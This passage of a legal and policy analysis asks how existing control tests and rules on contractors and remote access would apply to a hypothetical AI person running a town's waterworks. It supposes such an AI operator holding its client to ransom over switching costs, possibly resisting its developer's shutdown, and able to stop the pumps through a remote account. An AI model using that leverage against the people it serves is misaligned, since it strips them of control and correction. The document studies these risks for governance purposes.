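The contractor in the model owns the prison, so it needs no permission to make changes. The town owns its waterworks and has the right to forbid the chemical, but if its engineers never see the dosing records, the operator has much the same freedom as the model's contractor. Veolia's share of any savings in Pittsburgh gave it a similar incentive to cut costs, although it denies ordering the change of chemical there.

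The fraction λ also matters for dismissal. It is small if a successor can take over the manager's work from good records, and close to one if the work depends on what only the manager knows.

### Dismissing an AI operator

No town has ever dismissed an AI person, so this part of the argument is inferred from the human cases. If the town became unhappy with its AI operator in the sixth year of the ten-year contract, some parts of the exit would probably be easier than Puerto Rico's.

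An AI operator's records should be easier to copy than a human operator's. A human shift supervisor keeps some of what he knows in his head, but software can log every reading it receives and every setting it changes. If the town had received a copy of those logs each night, it would not need to sue for one. The contract would have to require the copies, and the town would need someone who can read them.

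The town could also try out a successor before dismissing the incumbent. A second AI system could receive the same readings from the wells and pumps and propose its own settings, without the power to apply them. After three months the town's engineers could compare the two. The same trial with human operators would be expensive, because each extra post staffed around the clock needs about five people. But since the plant would run only on the incumbent's settings, the engineers couldn't observe what the successor's settings would have done. They would also learn little about how the successor handles a solvent spill if none occurred during the trial. The incumbent might also control the connection that supplies the readings.

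Finding people to run the plant would be harder. On Long Island, the people who ran the grid could move from one employer to the next. At the waterworks, the fitters and laboratory staff would stay because they are on the town's payroll, but there would be no control-room staff to rehire. By the sixth year, the engineers who once ran the plant by hand might have retired. The town would then be unable to take the work back in-house, as Atlanta did, unless it had kept some of its own people in practice at running the plant.

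The logs would also be incomplete. The AI person might have learned that one well turns cloudy two days after heavy rain, and started reducing the pumping there in advance. The log would record the reduction but perhaps not the reason. If that knowledge is in the model's weights, the town doesn't have it, and it can't reasonably demand the weights, because an AI person's weights are more or less the operator itself. Running a copy of them under new management might also breach the ban on reproduction that Salib and Goldstein propose. In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's terms, λ would therefore be close to one.

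These effects push the switching cost in opposite directions. If good logs and a trial run reduced that cost from €3 million to €1 million, the AI person could demand only €200,000 a year above a rival's price for the remaining five years. If the town had to recruit and train a control-room staff from nothing and the cost rose to €6 million, the premium could be €1.2 million a year. The outcome would depend heavily on what the town had insisted on before signing, when it could still choose among several bidders.

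The town might also have fewer real alternatives than bidders. Ten AI operators that all ran on the same underlying model could share the fault that made the town want to leave.

Finally, the town could lose an operator it wanted to keep. If the AI person depended on a developer's model, the developer might withdraw that version because it had become unprofitable or unsafe, and the replacement might dose chlorine differently. An AI person with full legal rights might be able to stop its developer from shutting it down, but it would still need someone to supply its computing power. The town would probably have no contract with the developer or the computing supplier. Without one, the developer could withdraw the model with a month's notice or none, whereas LUMA must keep Puerto Rico's grid running until someone else takes over.

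## How does the law decide who controls an asset?

In Puerto Rico, nobody disputed that PREPA owned the grid and LUMA ran it, and the court only had to decide whether a contract was valid. Regulators often face the harder question of who controls an asset. Many laws restrict who may have control, and they would be easy to avoid if they covered only sales. Regulators therefore look for de facto control, which means control in practice, regardless of who holds title.

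The American regulators of radio, foreign investment and nuclear power each have a written test for who controls an asset. None of these tests was written for a town waterworks, so applying them to the AI person's contract is only an analogy, but it is useful because the tests give different answers.

### Six questions about a radio licence

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses companies to use radio frequencies, and a licence holder may not hand control to anyone else without the FCC's approval. This restriction covers both de jure control (control in law, such as a majority of the votes) and de facto control (control in practice), according to a court ruling published on Justia. In a 1963 case, Intermountain Microwave, the FCC used six questions to identify de facto control. Another ruling on Justia quotes these questions, and the table applies them to the town's contract,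 with the town as the licence holder.

| Question | Answer at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Who controls daily operations? | The AI person |
| Who makes and carries out policy decisions, including applications to the regulator? | Divided: the town sets the tariff and approves investment, but the AI person may prepare the paperwork |
| Who is in charge of hiring, supervising and dismissing staff? | Divided: the town employs the fitters, but the AI person gives them their daily instructions |
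| Who is in charge of paying the financing obligations? | The town |
| Who receives the money and profits? | The town, after it has paid the fee and any bonus |
| Does the licence holder have "unfettered use" of the facilities and equipment? | In law, yes; in practice, not without its own login |

The FCC considers the answers together, and no single answer is decisive. Those about daily operations suggest that the AI person is in control, while those about money suggest that the town is, so an official could reasonably decide either way.

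Past cases suggest that having the most money and votes in a company doesn't always mean controlling it. In 1991 an administrative law judge dismissed a licence application from La Star, a mobile phone company. La Star was eligible only if a local telephone company, SJI, controlled it. SJI held 51% of the shares, but the judge went through the six questions and found that SJI was not in control.

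In a case about another applicant, Ellis Thompson, FCC staff cancelled one paragraph of an agreement because it interfered with his ability to run the licensed business. They left a supermajority provision in place because it restricted only his right to sell, not his right to make daily business decisions. In property law, the right to sell distinguishes the town from its operator, but the staff cared more about the daily decisions.

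In a later case, two companies, SNR and Northstar, claimed small-business discounts in an auction of radio frequencies. An appeals court upheld the FCC's finding that DISH, a satellite television company with $13 billion in annual revenue, had de facto control of both, partly because it had contractual rights to manage almost all of their business. SNR and Northstar lost the discounts, gave up some of the licences they had won, and faced fines of hundreds of millions of dollars. But DISH had also put up most of their money, so the case doesn't establish that a management contract alone is enough for de facto control.

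### How spectrum leasing relaxed the test

The six questions made frequencies difficult to lease. A company that leases a frequency from a licence holder normally runs its own transmitters, so the answer to the first question would count against the licence holder, and the lease could amount to an unauthorised transfer of control. The FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003) replaced the Intermountain test with a "refined standard" for leases. The six questions still applied to other arrangements, including DISH's.

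The new rules created two kinds of lease. Under a spectrum manager lease, the lessee runs everything from day to day, but the FCC still treats the licence holder as having de facto control. In return, the licence holder must make sure the lessee follows the rules, resolve any interference, be able to inspect the lessee's operations, and keep the right to end the lease if the lessee breaks its terms. The licence holder only has to notify the FCC of the lease. Under a de facto transfer lease, the lessee takes over control and most of the responsibility, and the parties need the FCC's approval.

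By the first of these standards, the town would control its waterworks if it could dismiss the AI person for a breach and inspect its work. Most O&M contracts would meet this standard. It suits radio because neighbouring users tend to notice interference and complain. But a change in corrosion treatment can go unnoticed for months, as in Pittsburgh, and a right to inspect does little to help an owner that has no reason to look.

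### Foreign investment: control without a transaction

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Section 800.208 of its regulations (eCFR, *Control*) defines control broadly, as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised". A foreigner can get this power through shares, board seats, "contractual arrangements" or other means. In one of the section's examples, an investor with only 7% of a company's votes controls it because the investor can terminate the company's significant contracts.

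The definition lists ten important matters, including selling the main assets, closing a facility, approving the budget and appointing senior managers. The town keeps most of these powers under its contract. Hour-to-hour operation isn't on the list, and closing an intake valve for a night is very different from closing a facility. But the list also covers "similarly important matters", and CFIUS could argue that cutting off a town's water is one.

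That argument would probably never come up, because CFIUS also needs a transaction to review. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) defines a transaction as a merger, acquisition, takeover or investment, or the conversion of a right to shares into actual shares. A long-term lease or concession counts as a takeover only if the operator makes "substantially all business decisions" about the business "as if it were the owner".

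In the rule's own example, even a foreign company's 99-year concession to operate a toll road is not a transaction, assuming no other relevant facts. The American company that grants the concession must still perform safety and security functions and monitor the operator, and it can terminate the agreement for a breach. A concession for the town's waterworks might be a closer case, because the operator would itself perform the most important safety function, treating the water.

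An ordinary service contract falls outside the definition. CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, which reproduces neighbouring sections of the regulations, gives two examples. In the first, a foreign company buys a manufacturer's entire annual output of armoured vehicles under a long-term contract, and CFIUS cannot review the purchase. In the second, the company takes over the whole vehicle business by contract, including its factories, customer lists, technology and staff, and CFIUS can review the deal. The town's O&M contract is closer to the first example because the town keeps its plant, customers and most of its employees. CFIUS could intervene if the parties had chosen this form to evade review, but towns have many ordinary reasons for hiring an operator.

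The rules are much stricter about small investments in companies that deal with critical infrastructure. In another of the Treasury Department's examples, a foreigner buys 4% of the company that runs a container terminal at a strategic port and gets a say in which customers may use it. CFIUS can review that purchase even though the investor gains no control. The rules also cover investments in some contractors, such as the companies that operate a large oil storage site or run its cyber defences. A foreigner could therefore face review for buying a small stake in a contractor that comes with a say in its important decisions, but not for being hired as the contractor.

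A foreign company that supports American customers remotely, with no staff or assets in the United States, isn't a US business under CFIUS rules. If a foreign buyer acquired it, CFIUS would have no US business to protect, even if the company's technicians could log in to hundreds of American plants.

The separate rules on real estate do little to fill the gap because they define a concession as only the right to develop or operate infrastructure for certain ports, according to CustomsMobile's *Concession*. A public owner can sometimes get a review by requiring one. Some governments make bidders for a concession notify CFIUS and obtain its approval, according to projectfinance.law's *Concession Agreements and CFIUS*. Preparing the filing typically takes one to two months, and the review can take three more.

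All of this applies only to foreigners, and the law doesn't define when an AI person would be foreign. For a company, this can depend on where its managers direct its activities. That would be hard to determine for an AI person that ran on servers in four countries.

### A licence to operate a reactor

American nuclear law separates possession from operation and requires a licence for each. A company that wants to run a reactor must therefore be on the licence even if it owns none of the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to decide when a contractor has taken over enough of the work to need a licence.

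The NRC's *Criteria for Triggering a Review Under 10 CFR 50.80* (2001) bases control of a nuclear plant on "final decisionmaking authority", the authority to make decisions that the current licence holder can't modify or overrule. A contractor that only gives advice doesn't have it. An owner's manager who reviews decisions afterwards has it only if he can reverse them. The guidance lists 22 areas to consider, including starting the plant, shutting it down for repairs, postponing repairs to safety equipment, setting the budget and managing the plant's chemistry. It sets no threshold, but the more of these areas a contractor has the final say in, the more likely it is to need a licence.

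Several utilities in the American Midwest formed the Nuclear Management Company in 1999 by combining their operating staffs. The utilities kept ownership of their plants and the authority to possess them, but the company needed to be authorised on the plants' licences to operate them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the arrangement and amended each licence to allow the company to use and operate the plant. By the end of 2000, the arrangement covered, or was about to cover, six nuclear plants with five owner groups. Because the company was named on every licence, the NRC could easily see how much capacity it controlled, whereas no regulator had a similar list for the contractor with 60 small wind and solar portfolios.

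Other contractors gained a great deal of influence without a licence. In 1997 the company that owned the Maine Yankee plant hired Entergy Nuclear to supply managers, including Maine Yankee's president. The NRC's staff agreed that this needed no approval, because the managers also became employees of Maine Yankee, took direction from its board, and left final safety decisions to the company. A year later Illinois Power made a similar arrangement with PECO Energy for its Clinton plant. PECO supplied the chief nuclear officer, but he reported to Illinois Power's chief executive, and all the licensed reactor operators remained employees of Illinois Power alone.

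Exelon's contract to run Fort Calhoun, a nuclear plant in Nebraska, followed the same pattern on a larger scale. The plant had been shut since 2011, and in 2012 its owner, the Omaha Public Power District, hired Exelon to manage it for 20 years. Exelon brought in senior managers and its own operating methods, and the plant restarted in 2013. The power district kept ownership and the operating licence. It could also still decide to close the plant, and did so in 2016, sixteen years before the contract was due to end.

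The AI person would probably need a licence under the NRC's test, because it decides when to take a pump out of service, how to treat the water and when to shut the intake. The town's contract lets it overrule any of these decisions, which might satisfy the test on paper, since the test depends on authority. But the test's purpose suggests that the owner must also be able to use that right in time. On the night of the solvent spill, the operator has acted before the town hears of the problem, and nobody can reverse a decision to let contaminated water through once people have drunk it.

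### The Philippine grid

In the Philippines, the argument is about how much control a minority shareholder has over an operator. The state owns the high-voltage lines through the National Transmission Corporation (TransCo). A private company, the National Grid Corporation of the Philippines (NGCP), has run them since 2009 under a concession and a 50-year franchise from Congress. China's state-owned State Grid holds 40% of NGCP, and two Philippine companies hold 30% each. State Grid's share is the most the constitution allows, since a public utility must be at least 60% Filipino-owned.

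State Grid came in as a technical partner. According to *NGCP maintains independence amid allegations of Chinese control* (2025), the state power company owed 830.7 billion pesos by 2001, when a new law opened grid management to private companies and required them to have foreign technical expertise. NGCP says it chose State Grid to meet that requirement.

Some fear that State Grid, or the Chinese government through it, could shut the grid down. In 2019 CNN described an internal report for Philippine legislators that warned of this and claimed that only Chinese engineers had access to important parts of the system. The dispute has continued as relations between China and the Philippines have worsened. The Daily Tribune's October editorial *Our grid has a China problem* (2026) mentions sabotage, past blackouts and the power supply during a possible war. Nobody has publicly proved that State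 Grid has ever interfered with the supply.

BusinessWorld's *NGCP reiterates it is Filipino-controlled* (2025) reports how NGCP answered the allegations at a congressional hearing in January 2025. NGCP's vice chairman, Henry Sy Jr., said that the company alone controlled system operations, through its Filipino directors and staff. He said that no "single red button" could turn off the grid, and that the control system was isolated from the internet and every other network. A spokeswoman added that all the engineers were Filipino and that the system had no connection to outside service providers. Sy also said that 97% of power interruptions from 2016 to 2023 came from problems with supply, not transmission.

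The figure on interruptions measures reliability and offers little evidence of what State Grid could do in a crisis. The claims about engineers and network connections are more relevant because they concern operational control, but they come from the company under suspicion. Even an isolated system needs occasional repairs and new software, so an inspector would want to know who supplies them and how they reach the system. NGCP said it was open to a national security review, which could check these things.

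The American definition of control would not settle the dispute either. It includes a "dominant minority" of the votes, and State Grid is the largest shareholder, but the two Philippine companies can outvote it together. The FCC's first question, about daily operations, would favour NGCP if its engineers are all Filipino and work without outside direction. The result of the NRC's test would depend on whether anyone at State Grid could overrule the engineers.

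Some Philippine politicians and officials have proposed returning system operation from NGCP to the state. System operation is the work PJM does in its part of the United States. NGCP would still maintain and expand the lines. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said in 2023 that the government was prepared to take back control of the grid if necessary.

The government had not done so by November 2026, but had instead changed who may build lines. Under the rules described in the Daily Tribune's *ERC opens transmission projects to non-NGCP builders* (2026), power generators can finance and build certain connections to the grid, and TransCo can build priority projects or bring in others to build them. The regulator wants to reduce delays that have kept finished power plants from delivering their full output. The rules also provide for builders to hand completed facilities to the network provider,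 NGCP. NGCP said it was examining how the rules affect its rights under the concession and franchise, according to the Daily Tribune's *NGCP studying move to open grid projects to third parties* (2026). Head Topics' *Dismantling Power Grid Monopoly TransCo DOE NGCP* describes NGCP as still the sole operator.

In August 2026 the energy secretary still hoped that the country's sovereign wealth fund would complete a 19.7 billion peso investment in the grid operator by the end of the year (Lelis, 2026, *Garin hopeful on MIC-NGCP deal closing*). The deal had collapsed by early November (Lelis, 2026, *What NGCP loses in failed Maharlika deal*). The investment would have increased the state's financial interest in the company and might have given it more influence, but it would not by itself have put state employees in the control room.

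The AI person at the waterworks has no shares in anything, but its contract gives it access to the controls. State Grid is in almost the reverse position, with a large shareholding and disputed access to the controls. A limit on shareholdings has not ended the Philippine argument about control, and such a limit would not restrict the AI person at all.

### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the American tests to four versions of the AI person's role. The CFIUS column assumes that the AI person counts as foreign.

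| Arrangement | FCC's six questions | FCC's standard for leases | CFIUS | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O&M contract; the town has no login | Could go either way | Town has control | No review | AI person probably needs a licence |
| O&M contract; a town engineer on every shift can overrule the AI person | Town probably has control | Town has control | No review | AI person probably needs no licence |
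| Long concession; the AI person makes nearly all decisions and the town doesn't monitor it | AI person has control | AI person has control | Review | AI person needs a licence |
| Remote maintenance account only | Town has control | Town has control | No review | AI person probably needs no licence |

The tests agree about the concession and disagree most about the first contract, which is the one the town signed. The CFIUS test requires something like a purchase, which this contract doesn't involve. The leasing standard relies on the owner's right to supervise, while the NRC puts more weight on who makes the final decisions. The choice of test could therefore determine whether a law on AI persons covered O&M contracts, even if every test used the word "control".

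In the second version, the town avoids the NRC's test by hiring engineers for every shift. The engineers would need to understand the plant well enough to disagree with the AI person. If the AI person made hundreds of small adjustments in a shift and the engineer approved them all without looking, the town would have the final say only formally.

The remote account is the most worrying case. The town is in control under every test, because the AI person makes no policy, employs nobody and has no final authority. But the AI person can still stop the pumps if the town has failed to restrict the account. Some laws avoid this problem by regulating contractors or remote access directly, regardless of who controls the asset.

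## Which rules govern contractors and remote access directly?

Some laws apply to a contractor, or even to a single remote login, regardless of who controls the asset. Some of them regulate anyone who operates the asset, and others impose security duties on managed service providers, require clients to monitor their contractors, or bar clients from hiring certain contractors. Their drafters were concerned with blackouts, hackers and hostile governments, so whether these laws would bind an AI person often depends on details of wording that were not chosen with AI in mind.

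### Regulating whoever operates the grid

In 2005, two years after a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made the grid's reliability standards compulsory by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section, printed in the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* (2014), requires "all users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system to comply with the standards. eCFR's *Jurisdiction and applicability*, a current federal regulation, repeats those words. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Either body can penalise an operator that breaks a standard, even if it owns none of the system. FERC can also act against a company that is about to break one.

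According to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), the standards follow the basic engineering functions of the grid. NERC's register also follows these functions and lists generator owners and generator operators separately. If an investment fund owned a 200-megawatt wind farm and a contractor ran it from a distant control centre, the fund would register as the owner and the contractor as the operator. The owner must maintain the relays that protect the equipment, while the operator must keep to a voltage schedule and follow the grid operator's instructions. The two can divide other duties by written agreement. If the contractor is not registered, the registered company is responsible for the contractor's mistakes.

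The maximum penalty is now more than $1.5 million a day for each violation, and NERC imposes large penalties. In 2019, it announced a $10 million settlement with a utility over 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards.

Section 215 doesn't define "operator" or require one to be human. If the law recognised AI persons, one that contracted to run large power plants would probably be an operator in the ordinary sense, and NERC could register and fine it. NERC's rules on staff certification are a separate obstacle. The section's main limit is that it excludes local distribution, and therefore most of a town's own electricity network, and doesn't cover waterworks. Members of Congress have proposed a similar standards body for water.

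### Duties on managed service providers

The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, puts cybersecurity duties directly on MSPs. Its definition of an MSP covers companies that install, manage, operate or maintain networks and other information systems for clients, on site or remotely. A modern waterworks runs on such systems, so the town's operator might well be an MSP under the directive.

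Under the EU's NIS2 directive, a managed service provider (MSP) must control access to its systems, keep backups and manage the risks from its own suppliers. It must warn the authorities of a serious incident within 24 hours, give a fuller account within 72 hours and report again within a month. For large providers, member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement started slowly because most member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them.

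An AI person would fit the directive's definition of an entity, which includes any legal person that national law recognises and that can hold rights and duties in its own name. But the directive generally leaves out small companies, which the EU defines as those with fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. An AI person with no employees and few assets would count as small even if it earned €100 million a year from two hundred utilities. Member states can apply the directive to a small provider whose failure would seriously affect public safety, but an official would first have to identify that provider.

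The United Kingdom's equivalent is still a bill. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* describes it as an addition to cybersecurity regulations from 2018, which don't cover MSPs as a class. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add them and require regulated companies to tell their customers about some incidents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it would apply to MSPs even if they are established outside the UK, so it would cover a foreign control room serving British clients. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, describes the same 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines as in the EU. The most serious breaches could bring a fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

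TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, another law firm's guide, explains that the bill would automatically cover only medium and large MSPs, but regulators could also designate critical suppliers. A critical supplier must deal directly with an essential service, a digital service provider or a regulated MSP, and must depend on information systems to do so. A failure must also be able to disrupt the service and be likely to cause considerable economic or social harm. These criteria don't mention size, so they could fit an AI person with no staff. They could also fit a company like Kaseya, which supplied MSPs and not their clients.

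The bill has no enforcement record yet. ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website, reported that the House of Lords would begin the bill's committee stage on 1 September 2026. The website expected the bill to become law late in the year and most duties to take effect around 2028, after the government had consulted on the detailed regulations.

Both the directive and the bill treat an MSP as a company that hackers might use to reach its clients. They would help the town if someone stole the AI person's passwords. If the AI person chose a bad chlorine dose, it might not have violated either one, because nobody had compromised its systems.

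### Making the client watch its contractor

In telecoms, the UK puts the duties on the network company instead. Regulations made in 2022 under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 set the general duties, and a code of practice from the same year gives the details. The code calls outside firms with administrator access "third-party administrators", which include MSPs and equipment makers that provide support.

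A network company must decide what each administrator's account can do, and its contract must let it have particular people removed from the work. An administrator that serves several networks must keep them separate so that a break-in at one can't spread to the others. The regulations also require network companies to take proportionate steps so that they could, if necessary, keep operating without people, equipment or stored data outside the country.

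Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover, or £100,000 a day while a breach continues. It can't penalise a company merely for departing from the code, but it must take the code into account when judging whether the company has met its legal duties. There appears to be no public record of a fine for breaking the rules on third-party administrators.

These rules address cases like that of KPN, which lacked the records to show how often Huawei's staff had used their access. The rules would have helped Optus less, because Nokia's engineers had proper credentials and used them for approved work.

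NERC also makes clients responsible for their vendors. When FERC ordered a standard on supply-chain risk in 2016, it said the standard should not put duties directly on suppliers. A grid company with an important control centre must therefore be able to see which vendors are connected and disconnect them, whether the connection is a technician's login or an automatic link between computers. Since April 2026, a lighter version of this requirement has applied to less important sites. The standards also require criminal record checks on contractors' employees before they can access the more important systems. An AI person would have no criminal record to check, and the standards don't provide a substitute.

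These duties fall on the client, so they apply whether the contractor is a human-owned company or an AI person. But they work best for maintenance access. A grid company can safely disconnect a vendor if its own staff are running the control room. If the town disconnected the AI person, it would lose the only party that knew how to run the plant. On the grid, a contractor that registers as the operator may also become responsible for monitoring vendors' connections, which leaves NERC as the main outside check on the contractor.

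### The Texas ban on foreign access

Texas goes further and bans private businesses and public bodies from signing contracts that would give certain foreign-owned companies access to critical infrastructure. The *Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act*, which contains the ban, became law in 2021, while a Chinese-owned company was planning a wind farm near an American air force base.

The version for public bodies is the Texas Legislature's *Prohibition on Contracts with Certain Foreign-Owned Companies in Connection with Critical Infrastructure*. A public body may not make a contract relating to critical infrastructure if two conditions hold:

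- The contract would give a company "direct or remote access to or control of" the infrastructure.
- The public body knows that the company has its headquarters in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or that citizens or companies of those countries, or entities their governments control, own most of it.

The governor can add countries to the list. Critical infrastructure means a communication infrastructure system, a cybersecurity system, an electric grid, a hazardous waste treatment system or a water treatment facility. The definition sets no minimum size, so a small town's treatment plant counts. A contract for only the wells and pumps might not be covered, because the definition doesn't list them.

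The act does not define "access" or "control". In *Opinion No. KP-0410*, Paxton (2022), then the state's attorney general, used dictionary definitions of "access" as a means of approaching or entering a place and "control" as the ability to manage a machine, vehicle or other moving object. This definition of "control" is very close to operational control and quite unlike the American test for foreign investment. An O&M contract for the town's treatment plant would clearly meet the first condition.

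Paxton considered whether a utility could supply electricity and water to a factory owned by a listed company, and concluded that ordinary service gives a customer neither access nor control. Paxton (2021), in *Opinion No. KP-0388*, had earlier found that connecting a Chinese-owned power plant to the grid did give its owner access, because the plant could then send power onto the grid. A court could disagree, since the attorney general's opinions are only advice, and Paxton noted that the answer depends partly on the terms of each contract.

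The act has a large exemption for access that the client specifically allows for product warranty and support. Inverter makers have this kind of access, and the text doesn't limit how long it may last or what the manufacturer may do with it.

A company would normally pass the ownership test even if a Chinese investor held 40% of it, as State Grid does in the Philippine grid operator. The rule also applies only if the client knows who owns the company, but the chapter on public bodies doesn't require the client to find out and contains no penalty.

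Texas has added stronger enforcement for the grid. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2368* (2025) lets the state's utility commission fine a business up to $1 million for each contract that grants forbidden access. The fine falls on the client that granted the access. It applies only to electricity and telecom businesses under the commission's jurisdiction, so it would not cover most water contracts. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, can immediately suspend a company on reasonable suspicion that it meets the foreign-ownership test. The attorney general can investigate the information that companies give ERCOT. The commission's enforcement files are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well the enforcement works.

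### What enforcement in Texas has found

ERCOT enforces the law mainly through attestations, which are signed statements from its market participants. Market participants are the companies that generate, sell or trade electricity, or otherwise use the market's systems. Barber explains in *Implementation of Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act Requirements* that a rule approved in April 2024 also requires participants to report their measures against outside access and equipment or services from listed companies.

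ERCOT's general counsel presented the results to a Texas House committee in July 2026. *Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act (LSIPA)* (Seely, 2026) counts 2,287 attestations about company ownership. In 114 of them, the participant reported an affiliate that met the law's foreign-ownership criteria. The 107 of these participants that were still active all said that the affiliate had no access to ERCOT's systems. ERCOT had also expelled 33 participants that never replied to its 2023 request for an attestation.

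ERCOT had expelled only one participant for breaking the law itself, and it referred that case to the utility commission. Slides that Seely gave to the Texas Senate in April describe a participant that stated in its own attestation that its affiliate would have access, which suggests how ERCOT found the violation. A company that lied in its attestation might have been harder to catch. ERCOT now checks a weekly sample of attestations against commercial company records. In April it still couldn't identify the home country of half the reported affiliates, but by July that share had fallen to 4%.

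By July, 261 participants had reported buying critical grid equipment from listed companies, and 99% of that equipment was associated with China. Batteries, inverters and transformers were among the most common items. All 261 attested that the seller would have no unauthorised access. But authorised access for warranty and support is lawful, and the security measures participants reported most often, such as firewalls and multi-factor authentication, do little to stop a supplier that logs in with permission. Seely suggested that legislators consider requiring security measures for authorised access too.

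No participant reported buying critical services. This could mean that no listed company runs or maintains equipment on the Texas grid, but ERCOT was still working out which services count, so participants may not have known what to report. In April Seely also pointed out that the statute makes participants report services they buy, but the required promise about unauthorised access mentions only equipment. He suggested adding services. Services matter more than equipment for an outside operator, since an O&M contractor sells labour and decisions and may supply no equipment.

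Developers and O&M contractors also risk breaking the law if they use equipment from Chinese companies in projects connected to the grid, according to *Equipment Restrictions In ERCOT* (Gamache, Edney and colleagues, 2025).

The AI person's contract at the waterworks would fit the first condition of the Texas law almost perfectly, but probably not the second. An AI person that owned itself would have no shareholders whose citizenship mattered, and it might have no headquarters. It might not be a "company" either, which the law defines as one of several kinds of business that exist to make a profit. A human-owned contractor might instead use a Chinese AI model. If the model ran on the developer's servers in China and sent commands to the pumps, the contract with the developer might grant the developer remote access. If the contractor ran a copy on its own computers, the developer might have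 no access, though it would still have shaped every decision the software made.

### Lithuania removes the remote switch

Lithuania's law is narrower than the Texas act, but it deals directly with the manufacturer access that Texas exempts. Parliament passed it in November 2024 as article 73-3 of the country's electricity law, and it covers solar farms, wind farms and storage above 100 kilowatts. The European Solar Manufacturing Council's *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China* explains that entities from countries the National Security Strategy treats as threats, including China, must not be able to change a plant's output remotely or switch the plant on and off. The council represents European manufacturers that compete with Chinese ones, so it has a commercial interest in the ban.

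Plant operators are responsible for complying. LRT (2024), Lithuania's public broadcaster, reported that the country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above the threshold. Their operators may keep Chinese equipment but must add safeguards. For example, they might route every command through a control system in Lithuania that the inverter maker can't reach.

New solar plants in Lithuania had to comply with cybersecurity requirements from May 2025, and existing ones by 1 June 2026. Grid operators can now disconnect plants that don't comply, according to pv magazine's *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026). This could be worse for an owner than a fine, since the plant earns nothing until it reconnects.

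pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* describes two limits. The law does not restrict the sale or installation of Chinese equipment, and it applies only where the manufacturer has remote access itself, without a third party. A Lithuanian maintenance company could therefore still operate Chinese inverters. If it installed the maker's software updates without checking them, a hidden fault could reach the plants anyway.

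The 100-kilowatt threshold leaves out household systems, although manufacturers can access many of them remotely at once. Ten thousand 10-kilowatt home systems would have the same combined capacity as a 100-megawatt solar farm.

The law may already have changed. The Lithuanian government's *Lietuvos Respublikos elektros energetikos įstatymo Nr. VIII-1881* (2026), a draft law, proposed amending article 73-3 and adding another article after it. pv magazine's *Lithuania moves to revive renewables growth with sweeping reforms* (2026) reports that parliament later passed a wider set of amendments to the electricity law, mainly to encourage investment in renewables. Pakėnienė's *Lithuania moves to bar Russia and Belarus-linked firms from critical infrastructure* (2026) describes another proposal, to exclude companies with commercial ties to Russia or Belarus. That test would cover a contractor's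 business partners as well as its owners.

Article 73-3 would let an AI person from Germany run every large solar farm in Lithuania, but it would bar an AI person from China from remotely controlling any farm above the threshold. The law's method, which doesn't itself depend on nationality, is to identify particular commands, such as changing a plant's output, and require that certain parties be unable to give them. An engineer can test whether a manufacturer can still stop an inverter, which is much easier than working out who has de facto control of a company.

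### American rules on foreign technology services

The US Commerce Department has a more flexible power over foreign technology. Under a 2019 executive order and its regulations, the department can review transactions in information and communications technology and services from companies that a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, owns, controls or directs. It can prohibit a transaction or attach conditions if it finds an undue or unacceptable risk to national security.

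The regulations define a transaction to include continuing activities such as managed services, software updates and repairs, so they cover ordinary service contracts that the rules on foreign investment don't. A contract signed before the regulations took effect in 2021 can also be covered, because each later repair or update can count as a new transaction. A violation can bring a fine of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can lead to prison.

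The department has used the power against remote access. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and, after 29 September, from sending updates to existing customers. Those customers could keep using the copies they had lawfully bought. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, much like an MSP's agent, and Kaspersky could change it remotely.

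The power's flexibility is also its main weakness, because a foreign contractor needs no licence under these regulations and, unless a specific rule already covers its technology, can work until the department decides to investigate. The regulations could cover an AI person that took directions from a company in China, but not one that took directions from nobody and had no links to a foreign adversary, however many American utilities it ran.

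### Thresholds based on capacity

Several of these rules apply only above a certain size, and they differ in whether that size includes everything one party controls across all its clients. The table gives NERC's size thresholds for power plants in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are roughly equal to megawatts.

| Rule | Threshold | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| NERC registration: ordinary power plants | More than 75 MVA | One plant |
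| NERC registration: smaller wind, solar and battery sites | 20 MVA | One site |
| NERC cybersecurity standards: "medium-impact" control centre of a generator operator | 1,500 MW | All the generation the operator runs from that centre in one interconnection |
| UK bill: large load controllers | 300 MW | All the smart appliances one company can turn up or down |
| Lithuania's article 73-3 | More than 100 kW | One plant |
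| NIS2: managed service providers | Larger than a small company | The provider's own staff and finances |

NERC's 1,500-megawatt rule is the closest existing model for measuring aggregate control. It adds up the generation controlled from one room within a single interconnection, a grid whose generators all run in step. Most of the United States belongs to one of three interconnections. If a contractor runs thirty 100-megawatt wind farms in the same interconnection for thirty owners from one room, the contractor controls 3,000 megawatts. That is twice the threshold, so the contractor must meet stricter cybersecurity standards, even though no farm would reach the threshold alone.

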